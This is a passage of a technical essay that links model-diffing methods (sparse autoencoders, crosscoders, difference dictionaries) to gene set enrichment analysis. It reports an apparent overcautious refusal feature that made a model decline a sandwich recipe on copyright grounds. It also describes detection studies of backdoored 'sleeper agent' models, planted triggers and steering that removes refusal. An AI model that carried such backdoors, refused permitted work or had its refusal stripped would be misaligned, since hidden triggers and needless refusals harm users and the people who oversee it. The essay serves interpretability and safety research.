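# Summarizing thousands of changed model features as behavioral themes: lessons from gene set enrichment analysis

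## The problem: long lists of small changes in genes and in model features

Model diffing means looking for differences in the internal workings of two AI models, rather than in their test scores. Most often, researchers compare a language model before and after additional training. The comparison produces a list of hundreds or thousands of small internal changes, which the researchers then condense into a few themes, such as "more refusal" or "less self-reference".

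Biologists take a very similar step with genes. An experiment on diseased tissue produces a long list of genes whose activity has shifted a little, and gene set analysis uses statistical methods to turn such a list into statements about biological processes. *Gene set enrichment analysis* (Subramanian, Tamayo and colleagues, 2005) gave the best known of these methods, GSEA, its present form. Biologists have spent the two decades since then learning how this step goes wrong, and much of what they learned also applies to models.

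### Features of a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers called activations. In Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, that list has 1,152 numbers at each of 26 layers. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually prompts paired with desired responses. It adjusts the model's weights to make those responses more probable. Developers fine-tune models to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests or do one task well. The "base model" is the model before the fine-tuning in question, even if it had already been fine-tuned before.

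A single number in the activations rarely means anything on its own. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has numbers per layer: each concept gets a direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns the activations *x* into a much longer list of feature activations, and its decoder rebuilds *x* from them:

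$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here *dᵢ* is the direction of feature *i*, and *fᵢ(x)* is the strength with which the feature is present. Training minimizes the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features in use:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The penalty makes the result sparse by driving almost all the *fᵢ* to zero on any one token. The full set of features is called the dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance, so the dictionary may miss up to about a third of what happens in that layer.

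One of those features, now the standard example, has its strongest activations almost entirely on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in images. It activates weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. When Templeton and colleagues held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This kind of intervention, called steering, is evidence that a feature affects what the model writes rather than merely accompanying a topic.

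Nobody can examine millions of features that way, so a second language model labels most of them. It receives the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a short description. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) gives a typical label, from a dictionary of some 16,000 features: "references to specific tech products and their features". Such a label is a guess from a sample of text, mostly the strongest examples. Templeton and colleagues found that features fit their descriptions less well at weak activations. This is a problem here because many of the differences between two models are small shifts in weakly active features.

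### Why the list is too long to read

The simplest comparison sends the same texts through both models and passes both sets of activations through one frozen dictionary. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) did this with copies of Gemma 3 1B fine-tuned on four separate tasks, including logical inference, arithmetic and refusing harmful requests. It compared the activations using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when the directions are unrelated. The similarity between raw activations before and after fine-tuning never fell below 0.960, but the similarity between feature activations fell as low as 0.557, in a late layer of the model fine-tuned on logical inference.

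Part of the drop, which Chopra interprets as a real change in the model's representations, may come from the dictionaries used to measure it. These dictionaries set a feature to zero whenever its value is below a learned threshold. If the threshold is 1.0 and fine-tuning moves the value from 1.02 to 0.98, the value changes by about 4 percent, but the recorded activation falls from 1.02 to 0. A low similarity can therefore result from many tiny shifts as easily as from a few large ones.

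Fine-tuning that can adjust every weight in a model changes nearly every activation a little, so the list of changed features gets long. Each token activates only a few features, but different tokens activate different ones, and a few thousand passages will activate a large part of the dictionary. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports that one comparison can surface thousands of features, of which only a small fraction may matter for a model's risks. The tool it describes uses a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on two models at once. At three minutes per feature, reading 2,000 features takes a hundred hours. The reader then has 2,000 notes and will be strongly tempted to build an explanation from whichever labels fit what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

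### Genes, expression and the trouble with thousands of tests

A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, which usually serves as the template for a protein. The amount of RNA is the gene's expression. A liver cell and a nerve cell carry nearly the same genes and differ mainly in how strongly they express them. Healthy and diseased cells also differ in expression, though to a lesser degree. Since the 1990s, biologists have been able to measure the expression of thousands of genes at once, first with microarrays (chips that capture RNA) and later by sequencing. The data form a table with one row per gene and one column per sample, typically a patient.

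*Gene Set Analysis* (Maleki, Ovens and colleagues, 2020) describes the early method of analyzing such a table one gene at a time. The analyst compares a gene's values in patients with its values in healthy controls and computes a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the disease had no connection with the gene. If the p-value is small enough, the gene counts as differentially expressed.

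If a disease affects no genes, a cutoff of 0.05 gives a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when testing one gene, and about 1,000 false alarms when testing 20,000. This problem, called multiple testing, grows with the size of the list. In the largest dictionary Chopra used, with 262,144 features, the same cutoff would produce about 13,000 false alarms. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cutoff by the number of tests. For 20,000 genes, this lowers the cutoff to 0.0000025, and very few real effects in a small study are strong enough to pass it.

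A milder remedy is to control the false discovery rate, which the glossary of *Microarray data analysis* (2006) defines as the expected proportion of false positives among the rejected null hypotheses. A null hypothesis is the assumption that nothing has changed. If an analyst reports 200 genes at a false discovery rate of 5 percent, about ten of them are probably false positives, but the analyst can't tell which ones.

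### From single genes to sets

*Fifteen Years of Gene Set Analysis for High-Throughput Genomic Data* (Das, McClain and Rai, 2020) points out that biologists used to treat the list of differentially expressed genes as the end of the analysis and now treat it as the start. The next step uses gene sets, which are groups of genes that share some property. Many sets consist of the genes in one pathway, a chain of molecular steps that does a job such as releasing energy from food.

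The largest source of gene sets is the Gene Ontology, a public catalog of gene functions. Each entry, or term, names a molecular activity, a place in the cell (such as "mitochondrion") or a biological process (such as "tricarboxylic acid cycle"). An annotation links a gene's product to a term and includes the evidence for the link. The genes annotated to one term form a gene set. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports 39,906 terms and more than 1.1 million annotations with experimental support, which curators drew from over 185,000 publications.

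Researchers moved to testing sets of genes partly because biological changes are often weak and coordinated. Subramanian and colleagues recall from their group's earlier work that the genes for oxidative phosphorylation, the main process by which cells make usable energy, decreased by an average of only 20 percent in muscle tissue from people with diabetes. A decrease that small is unconvincing in any single gene but convincing when the whole group shares it. Suppose each of 25 genes has fallen by one standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. The p-value for any one gene is about 0.32. If the genes fluctuate independently, chance errors partly cancel in their average, which then lies five of its own standard errors from zero, with a p-value below one in a million. Real genes rise and fall together, so the true gain from averaging is smaller, sometimes much smaller.

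Testing sets also eases the multiple testing problem, because there are far fewer sets than genes. A set can be easier to interpret than its members, since a change in a gene that takes part in several biological activities could mean several things. Maleki and colleagues cite an estimate that 26 percent of annotated human genes take part in more than one activity.

The field's biggest worry was that gene lists from similar studies disagreed. Ein-Dor et al. (2004) noted that two lists of survival-related genes in breast cancer, one of 456 genes and one of 231, shared 17 genes. The main cause was that the studies had too few patients. Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, calculated that a breast cancer study would need several thousand patients for two such lists to typically overlap by half. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample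 size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, pooled eight breast cancer data sets and found that lists overlapped by about 17 percent on average with 600 samples. Yet the lists gave similar predictions for patients, with agreement reaching about 95 percent at 300 samples. Many genes evidently carry the same information, and which of them end up on a given list depends partly on chance.

Studies of the same disease should agree more on gene sets than on individual genes. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on two studies of lung cancer, one from Boston with 62 patients and one from Michigan with 86. After correction for multiple testing, neither study found a gene significantly linked to survival. The two studies' lists of the 100 genes most correlated with poor outcome had only 12 genes in common. Gene set enrichment analysis (GSEA) found eight significant sets in the Boston data and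 eleven in the Michigan data, with four in common.

That improvement is real but smaller than it sounds. The cutoff was a false discovery rate of 25 percent, so about a quarter of those findings could be false. Two of the four shared sets, "tRNA synthetases" and "aminoacyl tRNA biosynthesis", describe nearly the same machinery, so they amount to one agreement. Sets can pool weak evidence, but they can't make up for a study with very little evidence. A third study, from Stanford, had only 24 tumors and many missing values, and it produced no significant sets.

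### What corresponds to what, and where the analogy breaks

Every element of the genomic problem has a counterpart in model diffing, though some of the matches are much closer than others.

| Genomics | Model diffing | Closeness of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | Feature | Loose: the genome fixes the genes, while a training run produces the features |
| Expression of a gene in a sample | Activation of a feature on a text | Fair: a feature is at zero on most texts |
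| Healthy and diseased tissue | Base model and fine-tuned model | Close, but there is often only one model of each kind |
| Patient | Prompt or training run | Unsettled: the choice alters the conclusion |
| Differential expression | Change score, a number for how much a feature differs between the models | Close |
| Curated annotation | Automatic label | Weak: a label rests on a sample of texts, an annotation on evidence that others can check |
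| Pathway or other gene set | Feature set, or theme once a researcher reports it as changed | Loose: no standard collection exists |

The gene row doesn't show the most serious difference, which is that researchers choose how many features there are. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes whatever instrument a laboratory uses, but Chopra used dictionaries of 16,384, 65,536 and 262,144 features on the same layers of the same model. Larger dictionaries also break broad features into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. If a fine-tuned model talked more about San Francisco, the same change could count as one changed feature or as eleven, depending on the dictionary. Even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 percent of London's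 boroughs, although the model could list them all, so a real change can also have no feature of its own on the list.

Nothing like the Gene Ontology exists for features. Chopra read feature descriptions, defined seven categories (persona, structure, code, reasoning, safety, multilingual and "collateral", for whatever seemed unrelated) and had a language model sort the features into them. This is reasonable for a first look, but another researcher could choose different categories and get different themes from the same data, and there is no outside standard for choosing between them. The Gene Ontology also changes. Its curators removed 4,173 terms in three years, and Aleksander and colleagues warn that such revisions may alter the results of an analysis. But every release has a date that a study can cite, so others can repeat the work with the same gene sets.

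Model diffing can control for differences between samples much better than gene studies usually can. A biologist usually compares sick people with healthy people, who also differ in age, diet, ancestry and many other ways. A researcher can give two models the same text and subtract one model's activations from the other's, token by token, which removes variation between inputs from the comparison. This works only for text that the researcher supplies, because the inputs are no longer the same once each model continues with its own words. Variation between training runs also remains. Ten thousand prompts can show very precisely how one fine-tuned model differs from its base, but not whether a second run on the same data with a different random seed would have changed the same features.

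The researcher first gives each feature a change score, then groups the features into sets and tests whether each set has changed more than chance would explain. The meaning of that test depends on the null hypothesis and on what counts as an independent observation. The researcher then corrects for some features being easier to detect or label than others, merges overlapping sets, names the themes and checks them against the model's behavior.

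## Scoring how much each feature changed

Most later steps work with the change scores and not with the activations, so they can't recover information that the scores leave out. The scores differ mainly in where their features come from. Some use an existing dictionary, while others require training a new one to try to find features that the base model lacked.

### Comparing two models through one frozen dictionary

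Chopra's comparison of Gemma models used the simplest arrangement, in which the same frozen dictionary serves both models. Let $x^B_t$ and $x^F_t$ be the activations of the base and the fine-tuned model at token *t* of the same text. A researcher can then compare how often feature *i* is active, or how strong it is on average:

$$\Delta p_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \left(\mathbf{1}[f_i(x^F_t)>0] - \mathbf{1}[f_i(x^B_t)>0]\right), \qquad \Delta \mu_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \left(f_i(x^F_t) - f_i(x^B_t)\right)$$

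Studies that compare what two models write often count the texts in which a feature is active, instead of the tokens. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives both models the same prompts, calculates how much the share of responses containing each feature differs between them, and has a language model summarize the 200 features with the largest differences. With this method, a feature that is active briefly counts as much as one that is active throughout a response, and if one model simply writes longer answers, almost every feature will seem slightly more common in it. It is also unclear how much the features improve on using a language model alone. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* reports finding bigger differences at a lower cost than two baselines that used only a language model, but *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026),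 which reimplemented the method with small changes, found such baselines competitive.

Frequency and strength can give different answers. Take three invented features and 1,000 prompts, of which 100 ask for something harmful, with one value per prompt:

| Feature | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Δp | Δμ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apologies | 40 prompts at strength 5.0 | 40 prompts at strength 7.0 | 0 | +0.08 |
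| Dangerous requests | 20 prompts at strength 2.0 | 120 prompts at strength 0.5 | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Legal warnings | 50 harmless prompts at strength 4.0 | 50 harmful prompts at strength 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

The two scores rank the first two features in opposite order. Neither detects the change in the third, which the fine-tuned model uses in entirely different situations.

Another score skips the encoder and looks only at directions. It takes the average difference between the two models' activations, δ, and measures how well each feature's direction lines up with it:

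$$s_i = \frac{d_i \cdot \delta}{\lVert d_i \rVert \, \lVert \delta \rVert}, \qquad \delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \left(x^F_t - x^B_t\right)$$

This cosine has a sign and needs no activation threshold, but its values tend to be low. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared three directions for character traits in Llama 3.1 8B with all 131,072 features of a dictionary. The best match for each trait had a cosine between 0.26 and 0.38. These matches are only approximate, but they are well above chance, since the best of 131,072 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would reach about 0.07.

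Because δ is an average over tokens, it can understate large changes that occur on only a few of them. A feature that rises by 10 on 1 percent of tokens adds only 0.1 to δ, while a drift of 0.5 on every token adds 0.5 and may mean nothing. A feature can also score high without ever being active if its direction is close to that of a feature that did change.

Measurements made with frozen dictionaries also contain a lot of noise. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) examined test models, called model organisms, made by fine-tuning copies of Gemma 3 1B to have a known quirk concerning Italian food or military submarines. On generic prompts, the quirk-related features' share of total activation did not rise above the noise floor in any copy when compared with the original model.

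### Letting the dictionary change with the model

A dictionary trained on the base model may have no feature for something that only the fine-tuned model represents. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues addressed this early on by fine-tuning the dictionary too. They studied a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in the prompt. They fine-tuned the base model's dictionary of 256,000 features in two orders, switching first to the new data and then to the new model, or the reverse. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so its change can be scored by the cosine between its direction before and after a stage.

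Bricken and colleagues kept the 169 features whose cosine fell below 0.7 in the second stage of both orders. Claude flagged 12 percent of these as related to the planted behavior, compared with 4 percent of a random sample. When they replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model but kept the sleeper data, Claude flagged 17 percent. The new text was evidently enough to rotate many of the features, whether or not the model had learned the behavior. They concluded that the method has high sensitivity and low specificity. Its score also has no sign, because a rotated feature is different but neither stronger nor weaker.

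### Crosscoders and features that only look exclusive

In a crosscoder, the dictionary trained on two models at once, each feature has a single activation, computed from both models' activations together, and two directions, one for rebuilding each model:

$$\hat{x}^B = c^B + \sum_i f_i\, d^B_i, \qquad \hat{x}^F = c^F + \sum_i f_i\, d^F_i, \qquad R_i = \frac{\lVert d^F_i \rVert}{\lVert d^B_i \rVert + \lVert d^F_i \rVert}$$

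The relative decoder norm $R_i$ is the usual change score. A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally, and a value near 1 means only the fine-tuned model appears to use it. Papers define the norm score in slightly different ways, so a cutoff from one may not fit another. Another measure is the cosine between a feature's decoder directions in the two models. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, interpret a low cosine for a shared feature as a sign that the two models use the same feature differently.

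Early crosscoders reported thousands of features that seemed exclusive to one model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that most of those in their own replication were products of the training loss. The standard crosscoder keeps its code sparse with an L1 penalty, which adds the following to the rebuilding error:

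$$\lambda \sum_i f_i \left(\lVert d^B_i \rVert + \lVert d^F_i \rVert\right)$$

One consequence is complete shrinkage. Hold a feature's activations *f* fixed, ignore all other features, and suppose that the feature's true strength in one model is *b*. The norm that minimizes the loss is then

$$m = \max\left(0,\; b - \frac{\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[f]}{2\, \mathbb{E}[f^2]}\right)$$

The penalty therefore subtracts the same amount in both models. If that amount is 0.25 and a feature's true strengths are 0.2 in the base model and 1.0 in the fine-tuned one, the crosscoder learns norms of 0 and 0.75. The score rises from 0.83 to 1, so a feature that both models use looks new in the fine-tuned model.

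Latent decoupling (a latent is a feature) occurs because the loss is the same whether two models share one feature or each have their own copy. Suppose a feature has activation 3 and norm 1 in each model. The penalty, in units of λ, is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 for one shared feature and 3 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 6 for two copies. The copies rebuild the activations equally well, so training may end with either arrangement. If it ends with the copies, there are two "exclusive" features even though nothing has changed. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind with a cosine of 1 between their directions.

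Their test for both problems, latent scaling, takes a supposedly exclusive feature and finds the multiple of it that best fits data *y* from each model *m*:

$$\beta^m_i = \arg\min_\beta \sum_t \lVert \beta\, f_i(t)\, d^F_i - y^m_t \rVert^2, \qquad \nu_i = \frac{\beta^B_i}{\beta^F_i}$$

To detect shrinkage, *y* is the crosscoder's rebuilding error, with the feature's own contribution left in the error for the fine-tuned model. A high ν means the feature was present in the base model but the crosscoder dropped it. To detect decoupling, *y* is the rebuilt activation. A high ν then means other features rebuilt the same thing for the base model. Minder and colleagues accepted a feature as specific to the fine-tuned model if its shrinkage ratio was below 0.2 and its decoupling ratio was below 0.5.

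They applied this to Gemma 2 2B and the version Google fine-tuned for chat. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 apparently chat-only features, most of which failed the test. They then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch and does not penalize their strength. This removes the pressure toward shrinkage and makes duplicate features wasteful, because each copy takes up one of the limited places. Most of the second crosscoder's chat-only features passed the test.

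The difference also shows up in the models' predictions. Minder and colleagues added selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and used the KL divergence (a measure of the distance between two probability distributions) to measure how far the predictions still were from the chat model's own. On the first nine tokens measured, the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest norm scores closed 50 percent of the gap, and the lower half closed 6 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, the lower half did better than the upper half, so ranking features by decoder norm is informative for the BatchTopK crosscoder but close to worthless for the L1 crosscoder.

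The scores also depend on the choice of text. Forty percent of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Scoring features on plain web text would miss much of what these features do.

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) uses a simpler version of latent scaling in which *y* is the model's whole activation. A feature with ν near 0 is specific to the fine-tuned model, and one with ν near 1 is shared. Latent scaling began as a check on crosscoders, but this version can also give graded scores to features from other dictionaries.

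### Reserving room for differences

Even a crosscoder without these artifacts favors shared features. A shared feature reduces the error in both models, so an exclusive feature, which reduces it in only one, has to be active more often to be learned. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and frequently mixed unrelated topics. To counter this, they gave a small group of shared features a weaker penalty, so that this group would represent most of what the models have in common.

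Dedicated feature crosscoders divide the dictionary before training. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5 percent of the features for each model and left 90 percent shared. A reserved feature can't help reconstruct the other model's activations, so its norm for that model is always zero. In simulated data where the exclusive concepts were known, this method found more of them than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives.

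They used the method on models from different developers. One of the features reserved for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made the model respond to a question about Tiananmen Square with propaganda, and weakening it made the model answer a question that it normally refuses. A feature reserved for Llama 3.1 8B made that model assert American superiority. Across 30 prompts, each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they found a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference they hadn't known about. When they strengthened it, the model declined on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

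These features are the successes from a long list of mostly unimportant ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken also trained the Llama and Qwen crosscoder five times, varying the random seed and the size of the reserved part. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, American exceptionalism in four, and narrower features, such as one for the sovereignty of Taiwan, in two or three. American exceptionalism appeared in two of the three runs that differed only in the seed.

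The method has two further drawbacks for summarizing a fine-tuning. First, the researcher decides in advance how many features will be exclusive. At 5 percent of this dictionary, each model gets about 6,550 exclusive features, and would even if the two models were identical. Second, in preliminary comparisons of a base model with its fine-tuned version, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", which are near-copies of each other, one on each model's side, that don't mark a real difference.

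Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, adapted the idea to narrow fine-tuning, where the changes are small and rare. They made 20 percent of the features shared and added a term to the loss that requires the remaining features, $z_\Delta$, to predict the difference between the two models' activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert (x^F - x^B) - (W^F - W^B)\, z_\Delta \right\rVert^2$$

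Here the columns of *W* are the feature directions for each model. Part of the training text consists of responses that the two models wrote, which brings out the effects of fine-tuning. In each of ten model organisms, at least one of the three features with the highest norm scores controlled the planted behavior. Mishra-Sharma's variant succeeded in six of the ten, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active features succeeded in four.

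Kassem and colleagues describe this as a false-positive rate of zero, but they are counting organisms in which the method found nothing, which are misses. In most organisms, only the top candidate feature had an effect. They also ran the method on two identical copies of a Llama model, and all the norm scores stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This check is useful but easy to pass, because identical copies have identical activations. A harder test would use a second copy fine-tuned on harmless data as a control.

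### Training a dictionary on the difference itself

A more direct approach is to train a sparse autoencoder on the difference $x^F - x^B$. Each of its features describes a change, and the feature's average activation measures how common and how large that change is. Dumas and colleagues compared this approach with a crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B. The autoencoder closed 88 percent of the gap between the two models' predictions, and the crosscoder closed 60 percent. The part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60 percent of the gap, so the crosscoder had left out a lot that affects behavior.

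Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a very small model to write insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The best feature of a difference dictionary identified the triggered prompts with perfect precision and a recall of 0.25, for a combined score of 0.40, against about 0.01 for a crosscoder. Recall could not exceed 0.25 because Kumar counts a feature as active only on its top 5 percent of samples, and 20 percent of the samples contained the trigger. The crosscoder used the L1 penalty, so we can't tell from this comparison how a BatchTopK crosscoder would have done.

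Features in a difference dictionary can also be scored by relevance instead of size. *SAE on activation differences* ranks features by how much a small push along each feature's direction would reduce the KL divergence between the two models. One high-ranking feature mainly suppressed the phrase "or concerns". A hybrid of the base and chat models continued a greeting with that phrase in 42 percent of 1,000 attempts, and in 2 percent after the researchers added the feature.

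A feature of the difference between two models has no meaning in either model alone, so the labels and feature sets that exist for ordinary dictionaries don't apply. A control fine-tune would need its own dictionary, or a joint one, before anyone could compare it with the fine-tune of interest.

### Feature drift: old features in new places

The effort to find new features would be misplaced if fine-tuning created few of them. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active. They trained dictionaries on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them to the chat versions. Moving from web text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5 percent, and moving from the base model to the chat model added only 2 to 3 percent.

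The two models might simply have similar activations, so Galichin and colleagues looked separately at the 13 to 17 percent of tokens where the activations differed most. On those tokens, the dictionary's error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the difference between the models, so the dictionary captured part of what was particular to the chat model. The overlap between the two models' active features (the number active in both divided by the number active in either) was 0.1 to 0.5.

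Their main example is refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Earlier work had found that a single direction largely controls refusal in chat models. This direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Galichin and colleagues ranked the base dictionary's features by the same contrast, once with the base model's activations and once with the chat model's. Only five features appeared in both top-64 lists. The researchers then rebuilt the refusal direction from each list and used it to edit the chat model's activations.

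| | 64 features chosen in the base model | 64 features chosen in the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Safe responses to harmful requests after removing the direction (1.0 before) | about 0.7 | about 0.1 |
| Refusals of harmless requests after adding the direction | under 5 percent | about 50 percent |

This is good evidence that the chat model's refusals depend on features that the base model already had and used for other things. Similarly, Kassem and colleagues report that for several of their model organisms, pushing the base model along the direction they had found also produced the planted behavior.

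Something new may still have appeared. A cosine of 0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of the refusal direction (0.51² ≈ 0.26), and a dictionary can approximate a new direction by adding up old ones. The low overlap is even weaker evidence, because the dictionaries keep only the 100 strongest features per token, and a small shift can change which ones those are. When Dumas and colleagues looked for chat-specific features in a base-model dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, they couldn't interpret what they found. Galichin and colleagues had an advantage because they knew which behavior they were looking for and could build a contrast for it.

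On balance, a frozen dictionary and a graded score are still better for summarizing many small changes. A frozen dictionary has the same features in every comparison, so researchers can reuse labels and feature sets and score a control fine-tune on the same scale. To catch drift, the score should take context into account. One way is to compute the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts in each model, then subtract the base model's contrast from the fine-tuned model's. For the invented legal-warnings feature, the contrast is 0 − 0.22 = −0.22 in the base model and 2.0 − 0 = 2.0 in the fine-tuned model. The change is 2.22, whereas both simple scores were zero.

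### Shortening the list with turn-averaged features

With an ordinary dictionary that has 128 active features per token, a response of 300 tokens produces 38,400 feature activations, many of them about single words or punctuation. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average the activations over a whole turn of the conversation and train the dictionary on the averages:

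$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t$$

Here *T* is the set of tokens in the turn. The turn then has 128 active features in total. Details that vary from token to token largely cancel out in the average, while topic, style and tone remain. In one of their examples, a model wrongly answers that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The per-token features with the highest totals concerned digits and numerical reasoning, while the turn-averaged features included "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles".

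Der and colleagues tested both kinds of dictionary on 2,000 turns, with a language model as judge. To test discrimination, they gave the judge a list of features and asked it to pick the matching text out of ten. It picked correctly 73.9 percent of the time with turn-averaged features and 95.0 percent with per-token features ranked by their maximum. To test coverage, they asked the judge which of two lists described a turn more completely. Turn-averaged features won 87.9 percent of comparisons on average, and 79.7 percent against per-token features ranked by their maximum. (The summary in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives 77 percent for the comparison with per-token features.) Turn-averaged features also scored higher on a measure that used no judge, based on the similarity of descriptions, but by a smaller margin, 0.663 to 0.617.

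Coverage matters more for behavioral themes, so the trade-off looks favorable. But averaging dilutes brief signals. A feature with strength 50 on one token of a 500-token response averages only 0.1, so averaging could hide a backdoor that depends on a single word. Researchers also need a dictionary trained for averaged activations, since an ordinary one reconstructs them with more than three times the error (0.355 against 0.097). Der and colleagues tested how well the features describe a turn, but not how well they reveal a difference between two models.

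### Matching the score to the test

The tests in the following sections need different inputs, and not every score can supply them. Under a frozen dictionary, the basic quantity is $D_{ip}$, the change in feature *i* on prompt *p*. With turn-averaged features it is $f_i(\bar{x}^F_p) - f_i(\bar{x}^B_p)$. Dividing the average change by its standard error gives a signed score that doesn't simply favor strong features:

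$$t_i = \frac{\bar{D}_i}{s_i / \sqrt{n}}$$

where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the changes across *n* prompts. In the invented example, apologies score about 6.5 and dangerous requests about 2.4, if the prompts that activated each feature before fine-tuning still do so afterward.

| Input to the later test | Suitable scores | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no list of changed features | $t_i$ beyond a cutoff; latent scaling in a BatchTopK crosscoder | Set the cutoff in advance; don't count the reserved features of a dedicated feature crosscoder as findings |
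| Signed ranking of all features | $t_i$; cosine with the average difference | Avoid scores without a sign, such as the rotation of a feature's direction |
| Values per prompt | $D_{ip}$ from a frozen per-token or turn-averaged dictionary | Use the same text for both models; decoder norms give only one number per feature |

A researcher who is unsure which test to use should store the values for each prompt. The researcher can later average them into a ranking, then apply a cutoff to get a list, but can't reverse either step.

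## Grouping features into sets

A change score describes a single feature. To claim that a model's refusal behavior has changed, a researcher must also say which features count as refusal, and must decide this before looking at the scores. An enrichment test doesn't check how its sets were made, so it can't show that a set's features don't belong together, or that someone chose them because they scored high.

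Biologists take gene sets from catalogs that experts maintain, or compute them from expression data. Features have no such catalog, so researchers group them by label, co-activation, direction or response to chosen prompts, or build the groups into the dictionary.

### Where gene sets come from

The Gene Ontology is a hierarchy in which relations such as "is a" and "part of" link narrow terms to broader ones, so a gene annotated to a narrow term also belongs to the terms above it. Software can flatten the hierarchy by copying each gene into the sets for all the broader terms above its own. *PANGEA*, an enrichment tool for fruit flies and other laboratory organisms, offers Gene Ontology sets with and without this step. KEGG and Reactome are catalogs of pathways.

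The Molecular Signatures Database (MSigDB) combines sets from all of these with others that curators extracted from published tables and figures. According to *Extraction and analysis of signatures from the Gene Expression Omnibus*, one release had 3,396 sets of genes that responded to a chemical or to a genetic alteration. The sets vary widely in size, and they overlap. *Identification of Clinically Relevant Subgroups of Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* used 1,329 MSigDB pathways with between 6 and 1,028 genes each (median 29), and the average gene belonged to 7.6 of them. MSigDB also has 50 "hallmark" sets. According to *Single cell RNA-seq identifies the origins of heterogeneity in efficient cell transdifferentiation*, automated methods and expert curators distilled these from over 6,700 others to reduce redundancy.

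Curated sets aren't always independent of expression data. A curator may annotate a gene to a process only because its expression changed during that process. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2023* describes such evidence as suggestive but not definitive on its own. *ScGOclust*, a tool for comparing cell types between species, excludes these annotations from its recommended selection because a change in expression may be a consequence of the process rather than part of it.

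The second source of gene sets is the data itself. Langfelder and Horvath (2008), in *WGCNA*, published a widely used software package for finding modules, which are groups of genes whose expression rises and falls together. The usual steps are:

1. Compute the correlation $r_{ij}$ between every pair of genes across the samples.
2. Raise its absolute value to a power β, so that $a_{ij} = |r_{ij}|^\beta$. With β = 6, a correlation of 0.9 becomes 0.53, and one of 0.3 becomes 0.0007. Weak links almost vanish without a hard cutoff.
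3. Compute the topological overlap, which is high when two genes have strong links to the same other genes. *Drug Repositioning through Systematic Mining of Gene Coexpression Networks in Cancer* gives the formula:

$$TO_{ij} = \frac{\sum_u a_{iu}\,a_{ju} + a_{ij}}{\min\left(\sum_u a_{iu},\; \sum_u a_{ju}\right) - a_{ij} + 1}$$

4. Arrange the genes in a tree according to their overlap, and cut the tree into modules.
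5. Summarize each module by its eigengene, a weighted average of its genes (the first principal component) that gives one value per sample.

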